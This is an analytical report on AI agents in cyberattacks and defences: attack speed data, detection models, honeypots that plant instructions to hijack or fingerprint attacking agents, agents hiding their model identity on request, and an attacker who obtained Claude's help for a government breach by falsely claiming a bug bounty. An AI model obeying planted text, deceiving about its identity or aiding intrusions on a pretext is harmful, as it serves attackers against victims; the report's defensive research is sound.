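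Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, and that capable attackers can "at least in theory" get round detections faster than defenders develop them. The qualification matters because Anthropic does not report how long a rebuild took or how often a rebuilt version got past a real victim's defences. The agents could also test the malware only against products they had access to, so testing could not warn them that a defender's private signature would detect it.

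Signatures also still work against attackers who reuse familiar tools. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes four attackers whose agents the security company CrowdStrike traced between May and August 2026. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on such attackers, told Columbus that the agents used methods defenders already knew, only faster and in greater volume.

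Rebuilding malware does not change what the attacker does with it. GTG-20006 stole mail from at least eight organisations and registered its own devices in victims' systems to keep its access. A detector that monitors behaviour might catch both actions, which a signature for a malicious file would miss.

### Behaviour when a company runs its own agents

According to Meyers, human intruders issue dozens of commands an hour and agents issue about 1,500. An alarm with a threshold between those two rates would also flag a company's approved agents. If the furniture retailer uses ten agents to update the web shop and check invoices, and exempts their accounts from the alarm, an intruder who took over any of those accounts could run commands at an agent's speed without triggering it.

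AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argues that fixed rules designed around human activity cannot keep up with agents, and recommends baselines that adapt as the agents change. It sells a product that does this. But an intruder may be able to shift such a baseline gradually, for example by copying slightly more data each day until the system treats large transfers as normal.

Some legitimate agents also do things that a detector should flag. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) mentions findings by the research lab Transluce that agents probed for vulnerabilities while doing ordinary data retrieval. An alarm about such an agent's behaviour would be accurate, even though nobody had sent it to attack anything. Attackers can take over a company's approved agents too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite the 2025 s1ngularity case,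 in which attackers used their targets' own agents to manage data theft.

A narrower baseline for each agent would help with both problems. The agent that updates the retailer's web shop edits product pages and never needs the customer table. If it has its own account, a request for that table stands out at any speed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that operators of critical infrastructure also adopt agent identifiers, which are credentials that a system can verify cryptographically and use to record what each agent does. Fast activity without an identifier would then be worth investigating. An attacker who hijacked an approved agent would inherit its identifier, but requests outside the agent's narrow baseline could still reveal the attack.

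An offensive agent can also be noisy. On 21 September 2026, attackers exploited two unknown flaws in the helpdesk software of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that finds and reports software flaws. An agent carried out the rest of the attack. According to Help Net Security, DIVD called it "loud and very very messy" and said the agent had tried large numbers of passwords while attempting to intercept traffic, which spoiled the interception. DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes.

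### How fast attackers and defenders are

Breakout time, the best-known measure of an attacker's speed, is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives CrowdStrike's yearly averages as 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports similar figures from ReliaQuest, another security company. For defenders, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a system before somebody notices.

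| Whose cases | What the company measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike tracked in 2025 | First machine to second | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | Columbus |
| ReliaQuest's customers in 2025 | First access to another machine | 34 minutes on average, 4 at the fastest | Infosecurity Magazine |
| ReliaQuest's customers in 2025 | Time to data theft | 6 minutes at the fastest | Infosecurity Magazine |
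| Incidents that Unit 42 investigated | First access to data theft | 72 minutes in the fastest cases | Columbus |
| Incidents that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Dwell time | 14 days (median) | Help Net Security |

More recent cases are just as fast. CrowdStrike reported in August 2026 that one criminal group had gone from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The cloud environment takeover that Anthropic described took three hours, but it gave the attacker much wider control.

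These figures do not show how much of the speed comes from AI. The averages cover all kinds of attack, and CrowdStrike's chief executive described even the 27-second record as human speed with better tools. ReliaQuest says that 80 per cent of ransomware groups used automation or AI, but that figure counts old scripts as well as new AI agents. All these companies also sell faster defences. *Nowhere, man*, a 2026 report from Sophos, another security company, is more sceptical and concludes that AI hype "didn't deliver a sea change for practical defense".

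Mandiant's median of 14 days is much longer than any of the attack times. It was 11 days in 2024 and, according to TechTarget's *News brief*, 416 days fifteen years ago. The recent rise comes largely from long espionage operations and North Koreans hired as remote IT workers. Both try to stay hidden, and their median was 122 days, so the rise is weak evidence that defenders have become worse at spotting fast attacks. Organisations that found the intrusion themselves took about nine days, while those that heard of it from outsiders took a median of 25.

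DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes, but its team took 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine to contain the attack. Unlike a typical company, DIVD relied on volunteers who had to assemble in person. It credits its staff's actions and the separation between parts of its network with limiting the damage.

CrowdStrike used to aim to detect an attack in one minute, investigate it in ten and remedy it in 60. It has given up that rule, and its executives are still debating what should replace breakout time.

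### Why detection matters more against an attacker who never tires

Blocking an agent may gain the defender very little time. CrowdStrike traced a campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations in which an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the victim's defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had extracted five protected passwords from the server that controls the network's accounts.

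An agent can also keep attacking for hours despite repeated failure. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes an operator, whom Amazon links to China, who gave agents the addresses of East Asian universities and told them to gain control of a server. The agents spent about 16 hours attacking one university's database server and neighbouring machines without success. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) adds that they carried out 148 series of actions there. At another university, they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords in just over six hours, also without success. They finally found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program. They went from studying the program's interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and later took full control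 of the server.

A person might have given up during those 16 hours. A simple calculation shows why persistence changes the value of detection. Suppose an attacker must get through several layers of defence, such as a login page, a firewall between two servers and the permissions on a database. Each try at a layer succeeds with probability *p*. The defender catches each failed try with probability *d*, and catching the attacker ends the attack.

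An attacker who never gives up can pass a layer in two ways. The first try may succeed, which has probability *p*. Or it may fail unnoticed, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the attacker is then back in the starting position. The overall chance of passing the layer, *P*, is therefore

*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*P*.

Solving for *P* gives

*P* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If the defender never catches a failed try, *d* is zero and *P* is 1. The attacker always gets through in the end, however strong the layer is. The following table shows the chance of passing five layers when one try in ten succeeds:

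| When the attacker gives up on a layer | No failures caught | 1% of failures caught | 10% of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one try | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| After ten tries | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| Never | 100% | 65% | 4% |

Better detection makes no difference against an attacker who tries only once, because the layers of defence already stop almost everyone. Against an attacker who never gives up, raising the detection rate from 1 to 10 per cent cuts the chance of success from about 65 to about 4 per cent. Stronger layers also help, because they make the attacker fail more often. In this example, either halving the chance that each try succeeds or doubling the detection rate from 1 to 2 per cent lowers the attacker's overall chance of success to a little over 40 per cent.

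The university attack shows that a persistent agent can leave a lot of evidence. If each failed login had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of raising an alarm, 30,000 failed logins would have about a 95 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm. But Amazon learnt about the campaign from a Cairn control panel the attacker had left open on the internet, so the case doesn't show that the universities' alarms worked.

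### Lohn's model and its limits

Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analyses the same kind of attacker in more detail in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. In his model, each attacker learns from every failure but does not share what it learns with other attackers. Once an attacker breaks a layer, that layer stays broken for that attacker. When the defender discovers an attack, the defender uses the logs to identify which layers failed and repairs all of them.

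Lohn first works out the average number of failures an attacker needs to get through *n* layers, which is *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*. He then calculates the chance that none of them is detected:

(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*</sup>.

For the five layers above, Lohn's formula gives about 64 per cent at the lower detection rate, almost the same as the simpler calculation. At the higher rate, it gives 0.9 per cent, compared with 4 per cent from the simpler calculation. The results differ because Lohn uses the average number of failures, while the attackers who get through are mostly those who happen to fail less often than average. His formula therefore makes the defender look safer than the model's assumptions justify.

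The error grows with the number of attackers. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of 20 tries to break, and each try has a 5 per cent chance of being detected. He puts the chance of at least one breach below 5 per cent, but allowing for variation in the number of tries needed raises it to about 99 per cent. His main conclusion still holds, because seven more layers would bring the chance back below 5 per cent. Doubling the detection rate instead would reduce it to about 1 per cent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues likewise argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success.

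Both calculations assume that each failure is noticed or missed independently of the others, but a detector that cannot recognise a technique may miss it every time. Real companies also rarely have 15 or 22 independent defences. Finally, the calculations count only alarms triggered by failures, and an attacker who logs in with a stolen password may not fail at all.

Attackers can also return under a new identity. Lohn counts each return as an additional attacker who has to start again. If each attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success, 17 attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one breach. But if the defender failed to repair two of the broken layers, the returning attacker would need to break only the other three and would have a 15 per cent chance each time.

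Both calculations treat detection as the end of the attack, so neither accounts for the time defenders take to respond. An agent that issues 1,500 commands an hour can issue another 750 in the half hour after an alarm. Breaking all five layers takes an average of 50 tries, so the agent could probably finish in that half hour even if each try took ten commands.

A model from Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, deals with time directly. It assumes that every layer eventually breaks but delays the attacker. If breaking a layer takes time *τ*, and the defender finds and removes attackers at a constant rate *λ*, the attacker's chance of getting through *n* layers is

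*e*<sup>−*λτn*</sup>.

The table illustrates this with ReliaQuest's figures. It assumes five layers, each taking as long to break as ReliaQuest's average or fastest breakout. The defender's times include ReliaQuest's averages for containing an attack by hand (16 hours) and with AI (four minutes).

| Average time to find and remove the attacker | 34 minutes to break each layer | 4 minutes to break each layer |
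|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 84% succeed | 98% succeed |
| 1 hour | 6% succeed | 72% succeed |
| 4 minutes | Almost none succeed | 0.7% succeed |

Lohn concluded in 2019 that defenders do not necessarily have to be as fast as attackers, and the middle row supports this for the slower attack. A defender who takes an hour still stops 94 per cent of attacks when the attacker breaks a layer in 34 minutes, because there are five layers. Against the faster attacker, the same defender stops only 28 per cent. Both percentages would probably be lower in practice, since companies usually measure containment time from the first alarm rather than from the break-in.

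### AI triage and automatic response

In AI triage, a model reads the alarms, collects related records and ranks the alarms for a person to check. Lohn points out that defenders can set more sensitive alarms if AI makes the false ones easier to check. Suppose the more sensitive setting produces 2,000 alarms a day and an analyst needs ten minutes for each. Checking them all would take about 42 people working eight-hour days. If a model could reliably dismiss 95 per cent of the alarms, about two people could check the rest.

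The model may also dismiss real attacks. If it wrongly rejected a fifth of the true alarms, the 10 per cent detection rate in the five-layer example would fall to 8 per cent, and the attacker's chance of success would rise from 4 per cent to about 7 per cent, still far below the 65 per cent at the less sensitive setting. An attacker could try to cause more of these errors by planting misleading text in the logs the model reads.

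The public evidence on these tools is limited. ReliaQuest says that defenders using AI agents contain an attack in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours for a manual response. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the comparison could mislead if the automated system handled mostly simple incidents and left the difficult ones to people. Hugging Face was already using language models to sort its alarms in July, but the attacking agents still had more than two days to act.

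Some tools also cannot yet handle many alarms. AWS released a preview of an agent that investigates alarms from GuardDuty, its threat detection service, and limited it to ten investigations per account per day. InfoQ (2026) observed that this was enough for manual triage but not for responding automatically to the normal volume of alarms.

Triage alone doesn't stop an attack, so the next step is to let software act, for example by locking an account, cancelling a key, disconnecting a machine or shutting down a service. After the university attacks, AWS recommended responding automatically to high-confidence detections while people oversee the results, according to Mynavi News.

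Under the decision rule for classifiers, how confident a defender should be before acting depends on how much harm the action would do if the alarm were false. Suppose that a break-in would cost the retailer $500,000 and that acting on a true alarm would prevent it. Wrongly disconnecting an employee's laptop for an hour costs $200, so disconnecting it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.04 per cent. Wrongly closing the web shop for a day costs $100,000, which raises the threshold to about 17 per cent. At a hospital or a power station, a wrong shutdown could endanger people, so the threshold would be much higher.

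ReliaQuest's four-minute figure measures speed, but not how often the software disconnects something it should have left running. Without knowing both, a buyer cannot tell whether faster containment is worth the disruption. Attackers could also exploit automatic shutdowns. For example, if a burst of suspicious traffic is enough to close the retailer's web shop, anyone can close it by sending that traffic.

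Slowing an activity down is often less disruptive than stopping it. Lohn notes that defenders can limit transfer speeds or require a person's approval before risky actions. If the retailer limited large exports so that copying the customer table took an hour instead of a minute, an analyst would have most of that hour to investigate. A false alarm would only make an honest administrator wait.

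## Can decoys reveal that an attacker is an AI agent, and which one?

The defences described so far have to pick out an attack from a company's ordinary activity. A honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, largely avoids this problem. Suppose the furniture retailer's network produces a million events a day, ten of them malicious. An alarm that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless events gives about 1,000 false alarms a day. The retailer could instead set up a fake server called "payroll-backup" that nobody needs for their work. This might give one false alarm a month, since only a curious employee, a faulty program or one of the retailer's own agents would set one off.

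A decoy on the public internet is less useful as an alarm, because scripts scan every address all day. Researchers use such decoys to study attackers, and since 2024 some have tried to identify which visitors are AI agents. The base-rate problem applies here too, because nearly all the visitors are simple scripts.

### Planted instructions

Reworr and Volkov (*LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2024) modified a free program that imitates a server with remote login. In its welcome message, files and answers to common commands, they planted instructions for any language model reading them to run a particular meaningless command before continuing its task. A script would ignore the instructions because it does not understand text. A person might follow them but would need several seconds to read and type, while the researchers' own test agents took about 1.7 seconds.

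The honeypot therefore counted a visitor as a potential agent if it followed the instruction, and as a confirmed agent if it also responded quickly. Speed alone would not have distinguished agents from scripts, since most scripts also responded within 1.7 seconds.

Reworr and Volkov put the honeypot on ten internet addresses in several countries and gave some of them names that suggested government or defence systems. They recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents in about three months. One of the eight had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often waited more than ten seconds between commands, which they thought suggested a person who had happened to comply.

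The project's website, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later listed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed. Its monthly chart runs to December 2025. The 14 are attempts from seven internet addresses, so there may have been far fewer than 14 attackers.

The honeypot detected only about one potential agent per million interactions, so a tiny error rate could account for all of them. If one interaction in a million wrongly passed the first test, the honeypot would have recorded about 17 potential agents even if none were real. A script is very unlikely to pass the test by accident, but a curious person could, so the three confirmed cases are better evidence than the other 11.

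Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used planted instructions to stop agents rather than count them. Their system, Mantis, runs decoys next to a company's real services, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. It plants its instructions only after a visitor has exploited a decoy, because by then the visitor has shown hostile intent and because the researchers found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. A person who opened the same page would not see these instructions.

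Mantis can trap the agent in an endless series of pointless steps, which wastes the attacker's time and money. It can also lead the agent to give the defender control of the machine the attacker is using. Taking control of that machine is legally risky, and it may belong to an earlier victim. In tests with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mantis was more than 95 per cent effective.

### Why newer agents fall for less

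Criminals can use planted instructions to hijack honest people's agents, so developers have trained newer models to resist them. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six common kinds of fixed decoy, including planted instructions and misleading files, on six models. On average, the decoys influenced fewer than a fifth of an agent's 20 steps.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more direct test by researchers from both of the 2024 projects. Five recent models attacked a decoy server containing a written request to report which model they were. No model gave its true name in any of the 30 attacks.

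The request also exposed the decoy. The researchers read the agents' reasoning in 21 of these attacks, excluding any in which the agent had noticed the word "trap" in the lab machine's name. In all 21, the agent recognised the planted text as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 it then called the server a honeypot or a trap.

Planted instructions still had some effect. The agents sent something to the requested address 27 times, usually an empty message or a false name. A script would not have done that, so the method may still reveal that an AI is present even if it no longer reveals which one. But Reworr and Volkov's honeypot cannot distinguish an agent that ignores the text from any other bot. As models improve, the honeypot's count of AI agents could stay flat while the number of AI-run attacks grows.

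### How a Shibboleth trap works

The target of an attack can decide what an agent has to do to get something useful for the attack, even though it cannot question the agent. Pasquini and colleagues call their system Shibboleth, after a biblical story in which people revealed their origin by how they pronounced that word.

One of their decoys appears to hold access keys for electricity substations. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that GTG-1002's harness used to connect Claude to hacking tools. To open a session, the visitor must name the model it is running, in a field that looks like an ordinary part of the protocol. The visitor must then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The decoy releases the keys after accepting the last of these.

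This trap doesn't conflict with the agent's own task, so the agent has little reason to resist it. In 15 attacks by the five models that had never revealed their names to a planted instruction, the trap obtained the true name 14 times. No agent treated the field as hostile during the attack.

A trap is useful for identification only if different agents respond to it differently. Pasquini and colleagues measure this as discriminative power, which is the average difference between two agents' distributions of responses. For a step *g* and two agents *a* and *b*, the difference is the total variation distance,

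*TV* = ½ Σ |*P*<sub>a</sub>(*x*) − *P*<sub>b</sub>(*x*)|,

where *P*<sub>a</sub>(*x*) is the probability that agent *a* gives response *x*, and the sum covers all possible responses. The discriminative power *δ*(*g*) is the average of *TV* over all pairs of different agents. It is 0 if all agents respond alike and 1 if no two agents ever give the same response.

Suppose a login page asks for a username. One agent tries "admin" 80 per cent of the time and "root" 20 per cent, while another tries each half the time. The distance between the two agents is 0.3. If both were equally likely to be the visitor, a defender who saw one username could guess the right agent 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin. Agents can differ much more in a long text than in a single username.

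A trap with a low *δ* can still be very good at recognising one unusual model, because *δ* is an average over all pairs of models. If a step perfectly separates one model from 14 others that all behave alike, only 14 of the 105 pairs differ, so *δ* is 0.13.

Nobody can calculate *δ* exactly for real agents, so the researchers estimate it by experiment. Claude Opus 5 designs a trap for agents based on five models that are hard to tell apart. These agents attack the trap, and another agent then tries to sort the records by attacker. The attacking agents also answer questions about what made them suspicious, and Claude Opus 5 uses the results to improve the trap.

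### Names, writing style and harness

Agents often give false model names. Across three traps, 32 per cent of attacks included at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. On the MCP trap, 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at least once to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent running Grok 4.6 gave 69 different answers about which model it was in 123 attempts to open a session.

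Pasquini and colleagues therefore keep a list of retired models and obvious placeholders, and accept the first valid name that is not on it. This identified the right model in 89 per cent of attacks, compared with 76 per cent when they always accepted the first name.

If an agent gives no acceptable name, the system uses the agent's writing style instead. It counts sequences of two to five characters in everything the agent wrote, giving more weight to the rarer ones. It then compares this profile with stored profiles of known models and picks the closest. To add a new model, the defender needs only a few sample attacks by it.

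The researchers also tested the system on tasks and harnesses that it had not seen in training. They removed one of seven attack tasks, or one of three harnesses, from the training data and tested the system on the attacks they had removed. The second decoy in this table imitates an office that approves technical changes:

| Evidence used | MCP server | Change office |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name alone | 88% | 90% |
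| Style alone, familiar tasks and harnesses | 45% | 54% |
| Style alone, unseen task | 36% | 54% |
| Style alone, unseen harness | 41% | 51% |
| Name first, style if needed (all three tests) | 90–91% | 92% |

The combined result comes mostly from the declared name, and style adds only two or three percentage points. The rule for accepting names does not learn from the training attacks, so the stability of the combined result is less impressive than it looks. The results for style are a harder test of what the system has learned. They are modest, but still five to eight times better than a random guess among 15 models.

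Another limit is that the researchers could test few of the strongest proprietary models, because most would not carry out the attacks. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 through a programme for vetted security users.

Writing style reveals little about the harness, so another trap tests how the attacker's software behaves. It imitates a system for updating a group of machines and leaks three differently formatted passwords in a log. Some harnesses hide certain kinds of password before the model reads the log, so which password the agent uses, and whether it arrives complete, is a clue to the harness. The trap also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness stops waiting, and checks whether it runs several commands at once or one after another.

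Each observation rules out some of the four harnesses tested, which were Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. The researchers wrote the rules from the harnesses' source code before running the attacks, and correctly identified the harness in 92 per cent of the attacks. Three of the six errors came from observations that the model could have influenced, for example by sending one command at a time. The other three came from short attacks that left too little evidence. Only Claude Opus 5 used Claude Code, so the model's own habits may have helped to identify that harness.

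### When the agent hides its identity

An attacker who knows about the method can tell the agent to lie. When the researchers told six models to hide their identity and give a particular false name, the models obeyed in 92 per cent of attacks.

| Evidence used | No instruction to hide | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |
| Name first, but only if the system has a style profile for it | 100% | 79% |

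The combined method also fell to 8 per cent at first, because it accepted the false names. The bottom row shows a corrected version that accepts a name only if the system has a style profile for that model.

This correction worked because all three false names in the test belonged to models without a profile. If an attacker running DeepSeek told the agent to claim to be Claude Opus 5, the corrected system would still accept the claim. A safer rule would be to compare the text with the claimed model's profile and treat a mismatch as a sign of deception.

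The attackers also hid only their names. They did not tell the agents to imitate another model's style or have a second model rewrite the texts. Either step might have lowered the 77 per cent.

All the visitors in these tests were AI agents, so the results show how well Shibboleth identifies an agent's model, but not how often it would mistake a person for an agent. If a person wrote the log entry by hand, Shibboleth would still name the closest model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which covers agents that browse websites, similarly assumes that the website's owner has already established that the visitor is an agent, and tries only to identify its model.

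*FP-Agent* compared people with seven AI browsing agents as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a decoy website, and could tell the two groups apart by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. An offensive agent that sends commands straight to a server uses no mouse, so this method would not help much against most of the intrusions described earlier.

A small deployment of Shibboleth on the internet has recorded real attack attempts. In one, the trap identified DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which the researchers had included in their tests. Declared names can therefore reveal a model that the system has no profile for. But outside the laboratory, the researchers don't have known correct answers to check the trap's identifications against.

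### Detecting, identifying and delaying

Trace, another recent decoy, published by Ediga and Chattopadhyay in 2026, also identifies the AI behind an attack, using the commands it types on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that Trace identifies the right model family in 98 per cent of sessions. That is higher than Shibboleth's figure, but it does not show that Trace is the better system, because the test covered only seven families, each represented by one model, in a single scenario that Trace had been trained on. Trace also does not identify the harness.

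AgentSnare is a decoy designed to keep the agent busy. When the agent opens a part of the decoy that does not exist yet, a small language model generates its contents. A separate program records each made-up fact so that later responses are consistent with it. For example, if a fake configuration file lists a database server, the agent can later find that server.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare with four models and 15 web applications, and each model attacked each application three times. The agents directed about half of their actions at the decoys and based about 90 per cent of their claims of success on fake evidence. None exploited a real target. But agents can still reach the real flaw, so this defence works only as long as they keep pursuing the decoys.

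Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, remove that weakness by moving the attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code and plans decoy pages and fake passwords. When a visitor uses one of these, or sends an attack to a place that the plan marks as risky, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to the copy, so any later break-in affects only that copy.

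On 40 tasks with known flaws, this plan cut Claude Opus 4.8's successful attacks on the real application from 26 to five. It also cut those by ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies had used within weeks of its release, from 20 to none. However, only 31 of the 40 defended ARTEX runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none. In about half of the defended ARTEX runs, the attack worked on the copy.

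This evidence is stronger than a fall in successful attacks alone, because it shows that the agents could still write working exploits and that the router had diverted them from the real application. The main risk is that an attack succeeds before the router recognises the visitor as hostile. Each attacker in the tests also had its own entrance to the application, whereas an attacker on the open internet could change address and start again as an unknown visitor.

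| System | Detects an attack | Identifies the AI | Delays or diverts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworr and Volkov's honeypot | Yes | Only as an agent, not which model | No |
| Mantis | Yes, when a visitor exploits a decoy | No | Yes |
| Trace | Not its main purpose | Model family | No |
| Shibboleth | Not its main purpose | Model and harness | Not its main purpose |
| AgentSnare | No | No | Yes |
| Roh and colleagues' honeypots | Yes | No | Yes, to an isolated copy |

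A company that wants to protect its web shop would gain most from the last design, because knowing whether the intruder ran DeepSeek or Claude would not keep its customer data safe.

### What happens when agents recognise decoys

One objection to using decoys is that agents can learn to recognise them. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested this with two versions of an attacking agent that had the same models, tools and targets. One version also had a prompt explaining how to recognise common open-source honeypots. That version correctly identified 97 per cent of the honeypots, compared with 19 per cent for the version without the prompt, and mistook the real service for a honeypot 0.7 per cent of the time.

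Both versions had collected nearly the same evidence, so the uninformed agent had mostly seen the signs of a honeypot without recognising them. This is bad for defenders, because writing a prompt takes far less effort than training a better model. If the same error rates held across the internet, an attacker could avoid nearly all such honeypots while mistakenly skipping fewer than one in a hundred real targets.

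An alarm inside a company's network is less affected when an agent recognises a decoy, because the agent usually has to contact the server first, and that contact already raises the alarm. Recognition makes it harder to identify the agent, since a Shibboleth trap needs the agent to stay and write several texts. It also makes delaying tactics less effective.

Agents do not always leave when they recognise a decoy. In the test of planted instructions, agents kept attacking after they had called the server a trap. ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks with decoys, and in five of those 30 it correctly labelled something else as a decoy in the same report. Suspicion can also slow an attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional security testers, in which those who knew that decoys might be present made less progress, even when they could not tell which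 systems were fake.

The 97 per cent figure applies to widely available honeypots whose weaknesses other researchers had already published. A custom decoy may do better, but only until attackers learn about it. Pasquini and colleagues automated the design of new traps because they accept that every deception becomes less effective with use.

Defenders can also have a language model write the decoy's answers. *Honeyval* (2026) provides a way to test such decoys against attacking agents, which may announce that they have found a honeypot and leave. It limited spending on the model behind each decoy to $10 per run. A defender who put such a decoy on the internet would need a similar limit, because millions of visits from simple scripts could run up a large bill.

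### A model is not a person

Suppose traps at two companies both identify an attacker as DeepSeek running in Hermes Agent. If 30 per cent of offensive agents use that combination, the match makes it only about three times as likely as before that the same attacker hit both companies, because many unrelated attackers would also match. An attacker can also switch models halfway through a campaign, which would make one person look like two.

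The style of an attack may be no better a guide. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents profiles of known hacking groups, including their documented techniques and ways of working. After one message from a human operator, the agents worked by themselves. If such imitation works, an attack that shows a known group's habits could come from anyone who has read the published reports on that group.

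Evidence about the person behind an attack usually comes from sources other than decoys. Unit 42 identified DeepSeek and Hermes Agent in one campaign because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Knowing the model can still help investigators decide which developer to ask for account records, if the attacker used a developer's service.

### Why decoys cannot count AI-run attacks

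Finding 14 potential agents in 16.6 million interactions may not mean that AI-run attacks are extremely rare. An early post about the project, *Hunting for AI hackers: LLM agent honeypot*, reported seven potential agents and one confirmed agent after 7.6 million interactions. It drew the more cautious conclusion that hackers were at a very early stage of adopting agents for mass hacking.

The qualifier "for mass hacking" matters because the honeypot offered remote login on public addresses, which mainly attracts scripts that try every address they can find. An attacker who sends an agent after a particular ministry or retailer has no reason to visit the honeypot. Few of the people behind the 832 banned Claude accounts would have gained anything from a random server.

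Interactions are also the wrong unit for measuring how common AI attackers are, because one persistent script can make AI agents look rare even if many attackers use them. The busiest address on Palisade Research's list made 156,368 attempts, about 11,000 times as many as all the potential agents together.

Nobody knows what share of visiting agents the honeypot catches. Its 14 detections would imply about 28 attempts by agents if half of them followed the planted instructions, but about 1,400 if one in a hundred did. That share has probably fallen as models have become better at resisting such instructions, so the trend in detections is also hard to interpret.

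Pasquini and colleagues plan a larger network of decoys to track which models and harnesses attackers use. A wider range of decoys would attract more kinds of attacker, but the network would still count only agents that visit a decoy and stay long enough to be identified.

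## What can be seen when an attack uses several models, or one that nobody monitors?

Knowing which model ran an attack helps investigators most when somebody has kept a record of its use. A developer can see only how its own models are used. If an attacker uses models from two companies, each company has part of the record, and if the attacker runs a published model on a private computer, no developer has a record. Attackers were already combining models in the winter of 2025–26.

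### The attack on Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies. This appears to be the campaign that Dragos traced to a water utility. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that Gambit Security, which investigated the case, counted 195 million stolen identity and tax records.

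Claude Code did most of the hacking. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, based on materials from the attacker's servers. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability* adds that a separate program sent data from the hacked servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 structured reports.

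Anthropic could have seen the attacker's instructions, the exploit code and the results from the victims' networks, which were probably enough on their own to recognise an intrusion. OpenAI could have seen a program that submitted large amounts of server data and asked for reports in a fixed format, as many companies do with data from their own servers.

The reports themselves may have been more revealing. Gambit's Curtis Simpson described thousands of reports listing the internal targets for the operator to attack next and the credentials to use. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* attributes these reports to ChatGPT, but the article itself inserted that name into his quotation. If the attribution is right, OpenAI also held strong evidence of an attack or of a penetration test.

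The use of two models is therefore a weak explanation for why the campaign lasted so long. Particle.news' *Researchers* reports that the attacker first claimed to be working on a bug bounty and then gave Claude a detailed playbook. This false claim of permission may have done more to hide the attack than the use of a second model.

Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* says that researchers discovered the campaign only after recovering materials from the attacker's servers. According to Security Boulevard, Anthropic then investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. Anthropic's systems may have blocked some requests earlier, but the attacker still had about two months to work.

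### The FortiGate campaign

FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control traffic into and out of a company's network. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who compromised more than 600 of them in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through management ports that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, and AWS saw no use of flaws in the devices themselves.

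CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* reports that a custom program passed information about victims' networks to DeepSeek and Claude, which produced attack plans and ranked targets. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, DeepSeek did the simpler reconnaissance, while Claude assessed vulnerabilities and ran tools during attacks.

Anthropic could therefore have seen the most incriminating steps, but perhaps not how the attacker had chosen the victims. DeepSeek could have seen the reconnaissance if the attacker used its own service. But DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, and if the attacker ran a copy elsewhere, the company could not have seen anything.

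The two developers may not have known how large the campaign was. Another of the attacker's programs used thousands of stolen configurations to open connections and scan networks in parallel. Ordinary software can do this without querying a model about each configuration.

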